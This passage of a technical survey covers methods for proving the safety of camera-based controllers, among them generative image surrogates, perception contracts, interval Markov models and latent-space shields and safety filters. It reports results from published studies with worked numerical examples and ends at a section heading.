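Cai and colleagues also analysed a colour version at ten decisions per second, with a larger generator and a perception network that uses attention layers. After about 3,600 hours, they had proved 57% of the cells safe, found 35% unsafe and left 7.8% unresolved.

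These proofs cover little more than one image for each gap. The GANs vary the image through four latents, which are drawn from a standard normal distribution according to the description of the architecture. The verification let each latent range only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw puts one latent within those limits about 0.8% of the time, and all four about four times in a billion.

### One image per state

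Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, removed the latents, so their surrogate network generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that a GAN's latents have no physical meaning, which leaves no principled way to choose their range, and that a wide range can make the computed sets grow very large.

Its training penalises two kinds of error. The first is the pixel difference between the real and generated images, with more weight on dark pixels because the important objects in the test images are dark. The second is the difference between the policy's actions on the two images. The images affect a proof about the car's motion only through these actions, so this second term targets the errors that matter most to the proof.

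In a later version of the work, Geng and colleagues compared this surrogate with a GAN on four tasks, including emergency braking. With the same starting sets and verifier, the surrogate produced reachable sets between 2 and 637 times smaller than the GAN's. They found that the generator and policy networks caused, on average, between 67% and 78% of the remaining looseness, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The networks' share usually rose with larger starting sets.

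A surrogate without latents is appropriate if the state completely determines the image. This is true in three of the test tasks, which show simple drawings such as a pole on a cart. On a road, the same gap looks different at noon and at dusk. A surrogate without latents produces only one of these images, or a blend, so the proof does not cover the others. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

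### Calculating the image from geometry

A learned generator may fail to produce an image that the camera can take, and the computed sets may then miss states that the real system can reach. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid this by calculating the image instead of learning it. They describe a scene as a background and several objects. Each object has a picture, a mask that marks its pixels, and a formula for how it moves with the state. For a two-link robot arm, the first link's picture rotates with the first joint. The second link's picture rotates with the second joint and shifts with the end of the first link.

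The method bounds the value of each pixel over a range of states, layers the objects over the background and passes the bounds on to the policy. For example, an obstacle 2 m wide might appear 200/g pixels wide at a gap of g metres, which is 10 pixels at 20 m and 20 pixels at 10 m. For all gaps from 10 to 20 m, pixels within 5 of the obstacle's centre always show the obstacle, and pixels more than 10 away never do. Those in between can show either the obstacle or the road, so their bounds must include both colours. These bounds contain the image for every gap in the range, not just for sampled gaps.

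The method gives true outer bounds for any scene that fits its description. But somebody has to supply the picture, the mask and the formula for each object, and a wet road or an obstacle with a different shape would not fit the description. Estornell and colleagues demonstrate the method on three simulated control tasks with simple drawings.

### Latents with a physical meaning

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latents but tied them to physical quantities. Their surrogate for the colour version of the braking task has a single latent, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. An engineer can therefore state which lighting conditions a proof covers, which is impossible with a GAN's unnamed latents.

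The network draws an image as follows:

1. A linear layer turns the state into 32 small grids of 4 × 4 numbers.
2. Three convolutional stages double the resolution each time, up to 32 × 32.
3. The latent z rescales and shifts each channel h of the result, giving (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z), where γ and β are linear functions of z.
4. A final convolution produces the three colours, the latent adjusts them in the same way, and a tanh function keeps the values in range.

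The adjustment applies to a whole channel at once. It can make the scene darker or redder, but the positions of objects depend mostly on the state.

Akinwande and colleagues chose operations that verifiers can bound well. The only unusual one is the product γ(z)·h, in which both factors vary. If γ is at least a and h is at least c, then (γ − a)(h − c) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the linear lower bound γh ≥ ah + cγ − ac. Similar inequalities give the other bounds.

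They recorded 13,056 images over 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA and used 150 of the drives for training. The network has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

#### How faithful are the images?

On images from other drives in the same simulated town, the new model's typical pixel error was 0.118, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The colour GAN from Cai and colleagues had an error of 0.191 and has 130 times as many parameters. However, the comparison favours the new model, because it received the sun's altitude for each image while the GAN's latents stayed at their central values. The GAN's training images are unpublished and may have looked quite different from the test images.

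The taxiing task allows a fairer comparison, because its GAN was indirectly trained on the test images. Even so, a world model of the same size had a lower error, 0.032 compared with 0.041.

#### Five ways to settle a cell

The verification procedure applies increasingly specialised methods to each cell:

1. **Falsification** simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents. If any run ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
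2. **Forward analysis** bounds the possible images, actions and next states one step at a time.
3. **Refinement** splits the cell into smaller parts, usually up to 36, and accepts the cell only if every part is safe.
4. **Symbolic analysis** treats several steps together, as Cai and colleagues do.
5. **Backward analysis** starts from the collision states and works back in time. It tries to show that the states computed by the forward analysis for some intermediate moment can no longer lead to a collision.

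The table compares the results at 20 decisions per second. Each row covers 10,000 cells.

| Surrogate and method | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure resolves every cell of the greyscale benchmark, proving 65% safe and finding a collision from the other 35%. On the colour benchmark, it resolves 82% of the cells, 47% as safe and 35% as unsafe. The 374-hour figure allows only a rough comparison, because Cai and colleagues added up times from several machines.

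A third of the cells are unsafe, mostly because the car cannot brake hard enough rather than because of mistakes by the networks. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s each second, so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting range.

Backward analysis proved 4,216 of the 4,677 safe cells in the colour benchmark. Symbolic analysis proved none there and only three in the greyscale benchmark, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it contributes so little.

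#### What the colour result leaves open

On the greyscale benchmark, the first 80% of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the remaining 20% took 880. The procedure has so far analysed only three of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells. If computing time follows the same pattern, the whole colour benchmark would take about 3,600 hours.

The colour result also uses an easier perception network. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention network with a convolutional one, because verifiers still lack efficient bounds for attention. They measured the cost of this choice by giving each network about ten GPU-hours on the same block of cells:

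| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Benchmark's attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network is also the hardest to verify, so a developer who needs a proof today may have to accept less accurate distance estimates from the car.

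The greyscale verification is complete, but the GAN used as its surrogate produces poor images. They match the average brightness of the scene but lose most of its structure, and the GAN's latents barely vary. The colour surrogate is more faithful and covers a real range of lighting, but its verification is unfinished. Neither calculation fully accounts for rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

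### Latents that change within a run

In these proofs, the latents may take a new value at every step. For the braking car, the sun could be on the horizon in one image and overhead in the next, a twentieth of a second later. But the sun stayed in place throughout each training drive.

Letting the latents vary freely makes a safety proof stronger, because the free sequences include all the constant ones. But it can also make a safe system look unsafe. Suppose an aircraft overcorrects, so that each second its distance x from the centreline becomes

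x′ = −0.5x + z,

where z is an error between −1 and 1 m that depends on the light. It starts at x = 0 and must stay within 1.4 m of the centreline. If the light is constant and z = 1, the positions are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and no other constant value takes the aircraft further out. If z can change from 1 to −1, the second position is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 m, which breaks the rule. The failure is real for flickering light and impossible for steady light.

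A verifier can handle a constant latent by adding it to the state as a variable that never changes. With ten ranges for the sun's altitude, the braking benchmark would have 100,000 cells instead of 10,000, and the result would show which starting states are safe at which altitudes. However, the proof would not apply to a car that drives into a tunnel. Slowly changing conditions such as the sun's altitude are good candidates for constant latents, but shadows and glare need to vary.

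The choice affects simulations in the opposite way. If a program draws a new random latent at every step, it will almost never simulate a whole run in bad light. Suppose the car collides only if the sun is in the lowest tenth of its range for 50 steps in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 10^50 with a new draw at every step, but 1 in 10 with one draw per run. Random simulation should therefore include runs with constant latents, even if the proof lets them vary.

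### From the surrogate to the camera

A proof with a surrogate carries over to the camera if, for every state s and every image o that the camera could take there, some latent z satisfies

π(g(s, z)) = π(o).

The generated and real images can differ, as long as the policy acts the same on both. Developers can test this on recorded images, but testing cannot prove it for all images. Even rare mismatches add up over a run. In the 238-step braking benchmark, if each image independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an action outside the computed range, about 21% of runs contain at least one such image. Those runs may still be safe, but the proof does not cover them.

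Published fidelity tests do not measure this condition directly. Akinwande and colleagues report pixel errors and compare the distances that the perception network estimates from real and generated images. Their best pixel error for taxiing is 0.032, slightly larger than the 0.028 per pixel that the stress test used to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. Ordinary errors are less harmful than errors chosen to cause a failure, but this level of pixel fidelity cannot rule one out.

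Geng and colleagues made the most direct attempt to close the gap, in the earlier version of their work. They ran the system twice from the same random starting state, once with the original images and once with the surrogate's, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs. They repeated this for many starting states and used conformal prediction to turn the recorded distances into a bound. With 99 pairs of runs, for example, the distance for a new pair will be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded distance with a probability of at least 95%. Enlarging the computed set of states by this bound gives a statement about the original system.

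The enlargement can greatly reduce the share of successful cells that the method can certify. On the pole-balancing task, this share fell from 85% to 13%, because small errors in the pole's angle grow quickly. It fell from 93% to 65% for a swinging pendulum, but only from 96% to 94% for a car climbing a hill. Geng and colleagues enlarged only the final set, which is enough to verify that the pole is upright at the end but not that the car never collides. The later version of the work leaves the transfer to the original system for future research.

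The 95% applies to a randomly chosen starting state, so the other 5% could all lie in one part of the starting range. The "original system" in these tests was also a simulator, as with the taxiing and braking surrogates. To repeat the calculation for a car on the road, a developer would need many real drives with accurately measured gaps, including drives from states in which the car might crash.

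## Can safety be proved from a bound on perception errors?

Many vehicles that steer by camera use a vision module to estimate the state from images and a separate controller to act on that estimate. Proving such a vehicle safe may require only a bound on the estimate's error, not a model of the camera. A perception contract is an error bound chosen so that the whole system is safe whenever the bound holds.

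This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify a large system one component at a time. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) divides the argument into two claims. The first is that the vision module's errors stay within the bound, and the second is that the system is safe if they do. A program can prove the second claim because it involves only equations of motion and the controller's code. The first can only be tested, because nobody has formally specified which images belong to which state.

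### Braking one metre earlier

Let D(v) be the distance the car needs to stop from speed v. At 10 m/s, this distance is 15 m. The car is safe as long as its gap g is larger than D(v). A simple controller holds the car's speed if the car could still stop in time one second later, which requires g > D(v) + v, and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. At 10 m/s, it therefore holds the speed only at gaps above 25 m.

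Now suppose the speed is exact but the estimated gap ĝ is off by up to 1 m. If the true gap is 24.5 m and the estimate is 25.4 m, the controller holds its speed. The car then goes through (14.5, 10), (4.5, 5) and (−0.5, 0) and hits the obstacle. The remedy is to hold speed only if ĝ > D(v) + v + 1, so that braking starts at an estimate of 26 m. The proof has two cases:

- If the controller holds its speed, the true gap is more than D(v) + v. One second later it is still more than D(v).
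- If the controller brakes, the gap and the remaining stopping distance both shrink by v, so the gap stays the larger of the two.

A car that starts with enough room to stop therefore never collides, and the proof does not refer to pixels. However, the car sometimes brakes unnecessarily. Since the estimate can also be 1 m too low, the car may start to brake at a true gap of 27 m.

Distance estimates usually get worse as the distance grows. If the error can be up to 10% of the true gap, the controller has to multiply its threshold by 1.1 instead of adding 1 m. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer uses a single bound of 15 m for all gaps up to 150 m.

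| Speed | Threshold with exact gap | Error up to 1 m | Error up to 10% | Single bound of 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 26 m | 27.5 m | 40 m |
| 20 m/s | 70 m | 71 m | 77 m | 85 m |
| 30 m/s | 135 m | 136 m | 148.5 m | 150 m |

The single bound makes little difference at 30 m/s, but at 10 m/s it makes the car brake 12.5 m earlier than the 10% bound does. Contracts therefore usually let the permitted error depend on the state. The error a system can tolerate also depends on the state. Astorga and colleagues point out that a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge.

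Sometimes no true bound on perception errors is tight enough to prove safety. For example, a car that needs 105 m to stop from 30 m/s cannot be safe if its vision module may miss obstacles more than 100 m away. The car then needs a lower speed limit or another sensor.

### Building a contract from data

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It must satisfy two conditions:

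- **Conformance:** in every state x of the region considered, and under all the lighting and weather considered, the vision module's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system satisfies its safety rule even if an adversary picks each estimate from M(x).

Larger sets make conformance easier and correctness harder. Researchers have approached the balance from both ends.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) started from the safety requirement and worked out which perception errors it would allow. Their simulated car used a network called LaneNet to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading. For each part of the state space, they fitted a linear function to predict the typical estimate, then made the set of allowed estimates around it as large as safety permitted. CBMC, a program-analysis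 tool, confirmed that the car was safe if the estimates stayed inside these sets. They then measured how often LaneNet's real estimates did so. In some conditions more than 90% did, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poor match to the strong condition that they required the car to preserve at every step.

Astorga and colleagues looked for a contract written as a logical formula. One program generates a formula that covers all the recorded pairs of true state and estimate. A verifier then searches for a pair that the formula permits but would lead to an unsafe action. If it finds one, the first program uses this counterexample to correct the formula. They applied the method to lane tracking and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

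Li, Yang and colleagues started from conformance. Their algorithm, DaRePC, works as follows:

1. It samples states and lighting conditions, records the vision module's estimates, and fits a centre and a radius for M(x) so that a chosen share of the estimates, such as 90%, falls inside.
2. It computes the states that the system could reach if every estimate were in M(x).
3. If all of them satisfy the rule, it stops. If at some moment all of them violate it, it reports a counterexample.
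4. If only some of them violate the rule, it splits the set of starting states, removes lighting conditions from the contract's scope, and starts again.

The output is a contract together with the conditions in which it supports a proof.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

In the first of two case studies, a simulated aircraft descends towards a runway from 120 m above the ground. Its six state variables describe its position, two angles and speed. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into estimates of all of these except speed. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. In the second study, a drone with 12 state variables flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulator.

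| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | ambient light, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulated runs that obeyed the rule in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated runs that broke the rule in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Some of the rejected conditions would have been hard to guess. The aircraft's vision module worked well in normal ambient light with the sun in line with the runway. With the sun at about 14° to 23° to the runway, landing in the same ambient light was unsafe because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. In dimmer ambient light, sun at these angles compensated for the dimness and the landing was safe.

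The result also depended on the starting range. The proof covers starting altitudes from 118 to 122 m. When Li, Yang and colleagues widened the range to 100–140 m and made it longer, the algorithm instead returned a set of starting states and lighting conditions from which all 30 simulated landings broke the rule.

However, the proof requires every estimate to be inside the contract, and the measured shares inside it are well below 100%. About 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 safe landings fell outside, an average of 14 per landing, so the proof's assumption was probably false for most of these landings. They stayed safe anyway, presumably because the controller had time to correct occasional errors. One of these safe landings also left the computed set of reachable states. The proof is strong evidence about which conditions are dangerous, but it does not guarantee that any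 particular landing will be safe.

The shares are also slightly uncertain. Li, Yang and colleagues use a standard inequality to show with 99.9% confidence that, with 40,000 samples, the true share is at most about one percentage point below the measured one. Strictly, this requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but DaRePC uses the same samples to fit the contract and to measure the share. With so many samples, this probably makes little difference.

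Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the idea from staying inside a set to settling on the intended path. Their contract requires a Lyapunov function to decrease for every estimate in M(x). They use it to find the range of conditions in which the landing system remains stable.

### From the estimate back to the state

During a run, the car has the estimate but not the true state, so it cannot look up M(x). An inverse perception contract instead assigns to each estimate a set that should contain the true value. If the error is at most 10% of the true gap, then for an estimate of 27.5 m the true gap is between 25 and 30.6 m.

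Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested this on a real quadcopter landing on a pad marked with a printed pattern. They trained a small network on 5,000 measurements to output an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position or were too large. The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fitted into a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. Otherwise, it flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate failed in nine.

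The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues increased this delay by enlarging the camera's image buffer from one to five, without changing the pad, the light or the network, the miss rate rose to 11.05%.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use an inverse contract to correct a vision module while the car is driving. For each estimate, their program collects the states that could have produced it, picks the riskiest, and passes that one to the controller. In the example above, the car would act as if the gap were 25 m. They prove that this keeps the car safe under three conditions:

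- The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
- The set always contains the true state.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The third condition is natural for braking, since a car that brakes in time for an obstacle at 25 m also stops in time for one at 30 m. It is harder to meet for steering. Suppose the car could be near either the left or the right edge of its lane, and risk means distance from the centre. If the riskiest state is on the left, the controller steers right, which is the wrong action if the car is really on the right.

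Miao and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately extreme. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real vision modules. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception.

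In the 12 remaining cases, according to the logs, the true state was outside the set at some point, which breaks the second condition. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of steering controller also seems to matter. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe cases with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same vision modules and inverse contract.

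### An interval for every error

Under a fixed bound, an error that occurs once in a million images counts as much as one that occurs every second. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead model how often each error occurs. Their model is an interval Markov decision process, an MDP in which each uncertain probability is known only to lie within an interval. The method has three steps:

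1. **Build.** They divide the state space into tiles and record many estimates in each. If 10 of 200 estimates in a tile are one cell too high, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of that error runs from about 2% to 9%.
2. **Verify.** A model checker computes the lowest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula that any combination of values within the intervals allows. Call this 1 − β.
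3. **Validate.** They collect new data in the environment where the system will operate. Bayes' rule turns these data into a distribution over the true probabilities there, and the share of this distribution that lies within the intervals is the confidence 1 − γ that the model still applies.

The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, a run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − β. Here β allows for chance failures during a run, and γ allows for the model being wrong for this environment. If either 1 − β or 1 − γ is low, an engineer can therefore tell whether to improve the system or collect data in the new environment.

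In the first case study, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It used position estimates with artificial noise instead of images. In the validation tests, the verified success probability was at least 58%. Four data sets from the original environment gave confidences between 65% and 78%. If we treat the confidence as the probability that the model applies, the highest confidence gives a lower bound of 0.78 × 0.58, or about 45%, on the chance of success on the next run. Every recorded run succeeded, so the bound was correct but very loose.

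Peper and colleagues then shifted the noise in ten further environments. The real success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten. The separation is clear, but they left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model should still apply. The test therefore does not show whether validation would detect a slight change, such as a small movement of the camera.

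In the second case study, a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning drove a car up a hill, with a vision network estimating the car's position from noisy images. The model checker proved a success probability of at least 99.9%, but in both starting states reported for this result, the car was already moving fast near the top.

Wider intervals make the model more likely to cover the new environment, but they also lower the proven probability of success because the model checker has to account for worse cases.

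The reported confidence is also higher than the theorem justifies. It is the median over all tiles, so it can be high even if the model is wrong in nearly half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Even the lowest confidence of any tile would be too high, because the theorem applies only if the model is right in every tile. If the confidence were 99% in each of the waypoint task's 576 tiles, and the tiles were independent, the confidence that the model is right in all of them would be only 0.3%.

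### Is it enough to test the assumption?

Critics can object that these methods give proofs for the easy part of the system but rely on testing for the hard part, the vision network. If testing were good enough for the network, it might seem good enough for the whole car.

Astorga and colleagues reply that a contract specifies exactly what testers should look for. Testers can check "at a true gap of 50 m, the estimate must be between 45 and 55 m" one image at a time, which they cannot do with "the vision module must work well." They can record images in places where extra sensors measure the true position, or use an image generator to search for violations. Such a test is also more demanding than watching for accidents, because an error that does no harm on a dry road still violates the contract if it would be dangerous on a wet one. The roboticist Luca Carlone commented in Nautilus' *How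 to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that "you don't need perfect perception," as long as its errors do not put safety at risk.

I find the reply convincing as a case for contracts over vague requirements, but the numbers of tests are daunting.

Suppose a landing uses 1,000 estimates and violations are independent. For 99.9% of landings to be free of violations, the vision module can violate the contract only about once in a million estimates. To support that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million images with no violations. The 92.4% and 72.4% in the flight studies are far below the required level.

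The test images must also resemble those in actual use. Li, Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and the quadcopter's image buffer shows that even a small change can matter. Validation in the deployment environment, as in the interval model, addresses the problem directly, but only for conditions that occur during data collection.

### Policies without a state estimate

A perception contract bounds the difference between an estimate and the true value, so it needs a system that produces an estimate. Many deep reinforcement learning policies are end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns the image into an action, such as a braking command, and doesn't output an estimate whose error the contract could bound.

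The definition of a contract would cover this case if M(x) were a set of permitted actions instead of estimates. At a gap of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s, for instance, the only permitted action might be full braking. Testers could then check the policy's action on each recorded image. But every retrained policy would need new tests, whereas the test results for a separate vision module remain valid when only the controller changes, provided the car stays within the tested states. An inverse contract would also be of little use, because a command such as "brake" is compatible with a wide range of gaps.

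*VISION-SLS* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning scales to complex visual tasks but produces policies that are difficult to certify, while methods that rely on the classical separation of estimation from control rule out actions taken to gain information. For example, a car behind a parked van might need to edge sideways to see whether the road is clear. The quadcopter takes a simple action of this kind when it measures again because the ellipsoid is too large, although Sun and colleagues do not guarantee that the next measurement will be better.

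## Can safety be checked inside a learned world model?

Perception contracts are hard to apply to an end-to-end policy, but a shield can still protect the policy if it can predict where each action would lead. These predictions can come from a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions how a scene develops. Unlike the camera surrogates in the taxiing and braking proofs, a world model never receives the true state.

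A common design is the recurrent state-space model, which compresses each image into a latent vector, a short list of numbers whose meaning nobody sets in advance. It has three main parts:

1. A memory h_t combines the previous memory, latent vector and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. An encoder receives h_t and the new image and produces the latent vector z_t.
3. A predictor produces its own version of z_t from h_t alone, without the image.

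Training makes the predictor's output match the encoder's, and usually also requires a decoder to reconstruct the image from h_t and z_t. After training, the model can run without the encoder by taking its own predicted latents as input at each step, which produces what researchers call an imagined future. In the earlier fog example, h_t could carry information about the gap from when the obstacle was last clearly visible.

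### Trying an action before taking it

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced latent shielding, which replaces the hand-written model of a classical shield with a world model. They added a small network that predicts from the latent state whether the rule has been violated. Its training labels come from the environment, which reports at each step whether a violation has occurred. When the policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

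1. It imagines N futures of H steps. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the policy's own choices plus a little noise.
2. It counts the futures that contain a predicted violation.
3. If their share exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds a safe one. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

The main test was a grid world in which an agent has to reach black squares and avoid red ones. The world model compresses each image from 12,288 numbers to a latent state of 230. The shield imagined 20 futures of only two steps each. He and colleagues compared it with no shield and with a shield that looks ahead using the simulator itself:

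| Shield | Violations per test episode, fixed map | Violations per test episode, generated maps | Violations in training, fixed map | Violations in training, generated maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 33.7 | 2,306 | 15,309 |
| Latent | 0.30 | 4.50 | 1,262 | 14,018 |
| With the simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent shield removed most violations after training, but on the generated maps it removed only 8% of violations during training. Some violations during training are unavoidable because the model has to learn from examples what a violation looks like. A poorly trained shield can also do harm. If the violation network starts out labelling every state unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring and collecting the data that would correct the network. He et al. therefore switched the shield on gradually.

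### How many futures are enough?

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives a guarantee for a similar method, approximate model-based shielding. Its rule, P≥1−Δ(G≤n Ψ), requires the condition Ψ to hold now and for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − Δ. Ψ can combine several propositions, as in "no collision, and if the light is red, the car is stationary".

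The shield estimates this probability as the share of imagined futures without a violation. If the share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where ε allows for error in the estimate, the shield allows the policy's action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimise violations chooses the action. In the experiments, Δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.09, so at least 99% of the futures had to be safe. The shield sampled 512 futures at each step, so at most five could contain a violation.

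If the futures came from a perfect model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality would give the number m needed for the estimate to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 5.298 / 0.005, or 1,060 futures. A learned model requires four times as many. The proof reserves half of the permitted error for the model's errors, so the sampling error must be half as large, and m grows with the square of 1/ε.

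| Permitted error ε | Futures from a perfect model | Futures from a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 328 | 1,309 |
| 0.05 | 1,060 | 4,239 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 105,967 |

The required number of sampled futures does not depend on the size of the image or the length of the futures, which makes sampling attractive for cameras. However, the shield must sample that many for every decision, so detecting risks of one in a thousand would need millions of futures several times a second. The 512 futures in the experiments were enough for a perfect model at ε = 0.09, but fewer than half of what the theorem requires for a learned model.

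The 99% confidence also applies to only one decision at a time. In an episode of 1,000 steps, up to ten estimates on average could be off by more than ε. The permitted risk is high too, since an allowed action may carry a 10% chance of a violation within the shield's 30-step horizon, and this allowance renews at every step. When the shield intervenes, safety depends on the backup policy, which the guarantee assumes has been trained successfully.

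### How model error adds up

Sampling more futures from a learned world model does not correct the model's errors. If the model underestimates the length of a skid, even a million sampled futures will give a precise but wrong estimate of the probability of a safety violation.

Suppose that at each step the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most d. If we run the model and the real world side by side, we can match their random outcomes so that they diverge with probability at most d at each step. The probability that they have diverged after n steps is then at most nd, so the estimated probability of a violation can be wrong by up to nd. With d = 0.01, the error can reach 2 percentage points after two steps and 30 after 30 steps. A longer horizon lets the shield detect dangers earlier but makes its estimate less reliable.

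Goodall and Belardinelli express the per-step error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If it is at most α in every state, then d is at most √(α/2). To keep the model's share of the error below ε/2, they require

α ≤ ε² / (2n²).

For ε = 0.05 and n = 30, this means that d can be at most about 0.0008. In every state, the probability the model assigns to any next-step event must therefore be within about 0.0008 of the true probability. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. For a camera on a real road, nobody knows the true distribution to compare the model with.

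A hidden state requires two more assumptions. The latent state must retain everything in past images that is relevant to the future, and the program must correctly recognise violations in imagined futures. In the proof, the rule is checked on true states, but the shield relies on a learned predictor.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with images of 64 × 64 pixels. At first the policy and the shield fought for control. The policy kept steering towards a goal through a hazardous area, and the backup policy kept braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore added a penalty for violations to the policy's training as well. The table compares the shield with a constrained method that uses the same kind of world model:

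| Task | Violations in training, with shield | Violations in training, constrained method | Final return, with shield | Final return, constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, one kind of hazard | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, two kinds of hazard | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car, one kind of hazard | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield cut violations by 43% to 63% but also reduced reward. With the shield, the first task still had about nine violations per 1,000 training steps.

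### Latent safety filters

A sampled future shows what happens if the current policy continues. A safety check based on sampled futures may therefore take control from a reckless policy long before it is in real danger. A latent safety filter instead estimates whether any sequence of actions could still prevent a failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy designed the filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025).

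The filter needs a failure classifier ℓ, which assigns a positive number to latent states from safe images and a negative number to those from images of a failure. People can label the training images by hand. A value function V then extends the classifier's verdict into the future:

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)),

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if the present state is already a failure, or if every action leads to a state where V is negative.

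In the example of the car on the grid, let ℓ be −1 after a crash and 1 otherwise. At a gap of 1 and a speed of 2, the car has not crashed, so ℓ = 1. But both braking and holding speed lead to a crash, so V = min(1, −1) = −1. At a gap of 3 and the same speed, braking leads to a safe state, so V = 1. The states where V is positive are exactly the winning region of the classical shield.

The override rule needs only one imagined step. The filter predicts the latent state z′ that would follow the proposed action and allows the action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest V. The calculation that a sampling shield repeats at every step is done beforehand, when V is trained.

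Nobody can compute V exactly for a latent vector with hundreds of entries, so Nakamura and colleagues train a network to approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. For this they use a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min(ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)).

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. It also makes distant failures count for less. If a crash is inevitable but k steps away, the grid car's value is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.95, this is positive when the crash is 14 or more steps away, so a threshold of zero would miss it. Raising the threshold makes the filter act earlier. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on a real robot, mainly to allow for numerical errors and delays.

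### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

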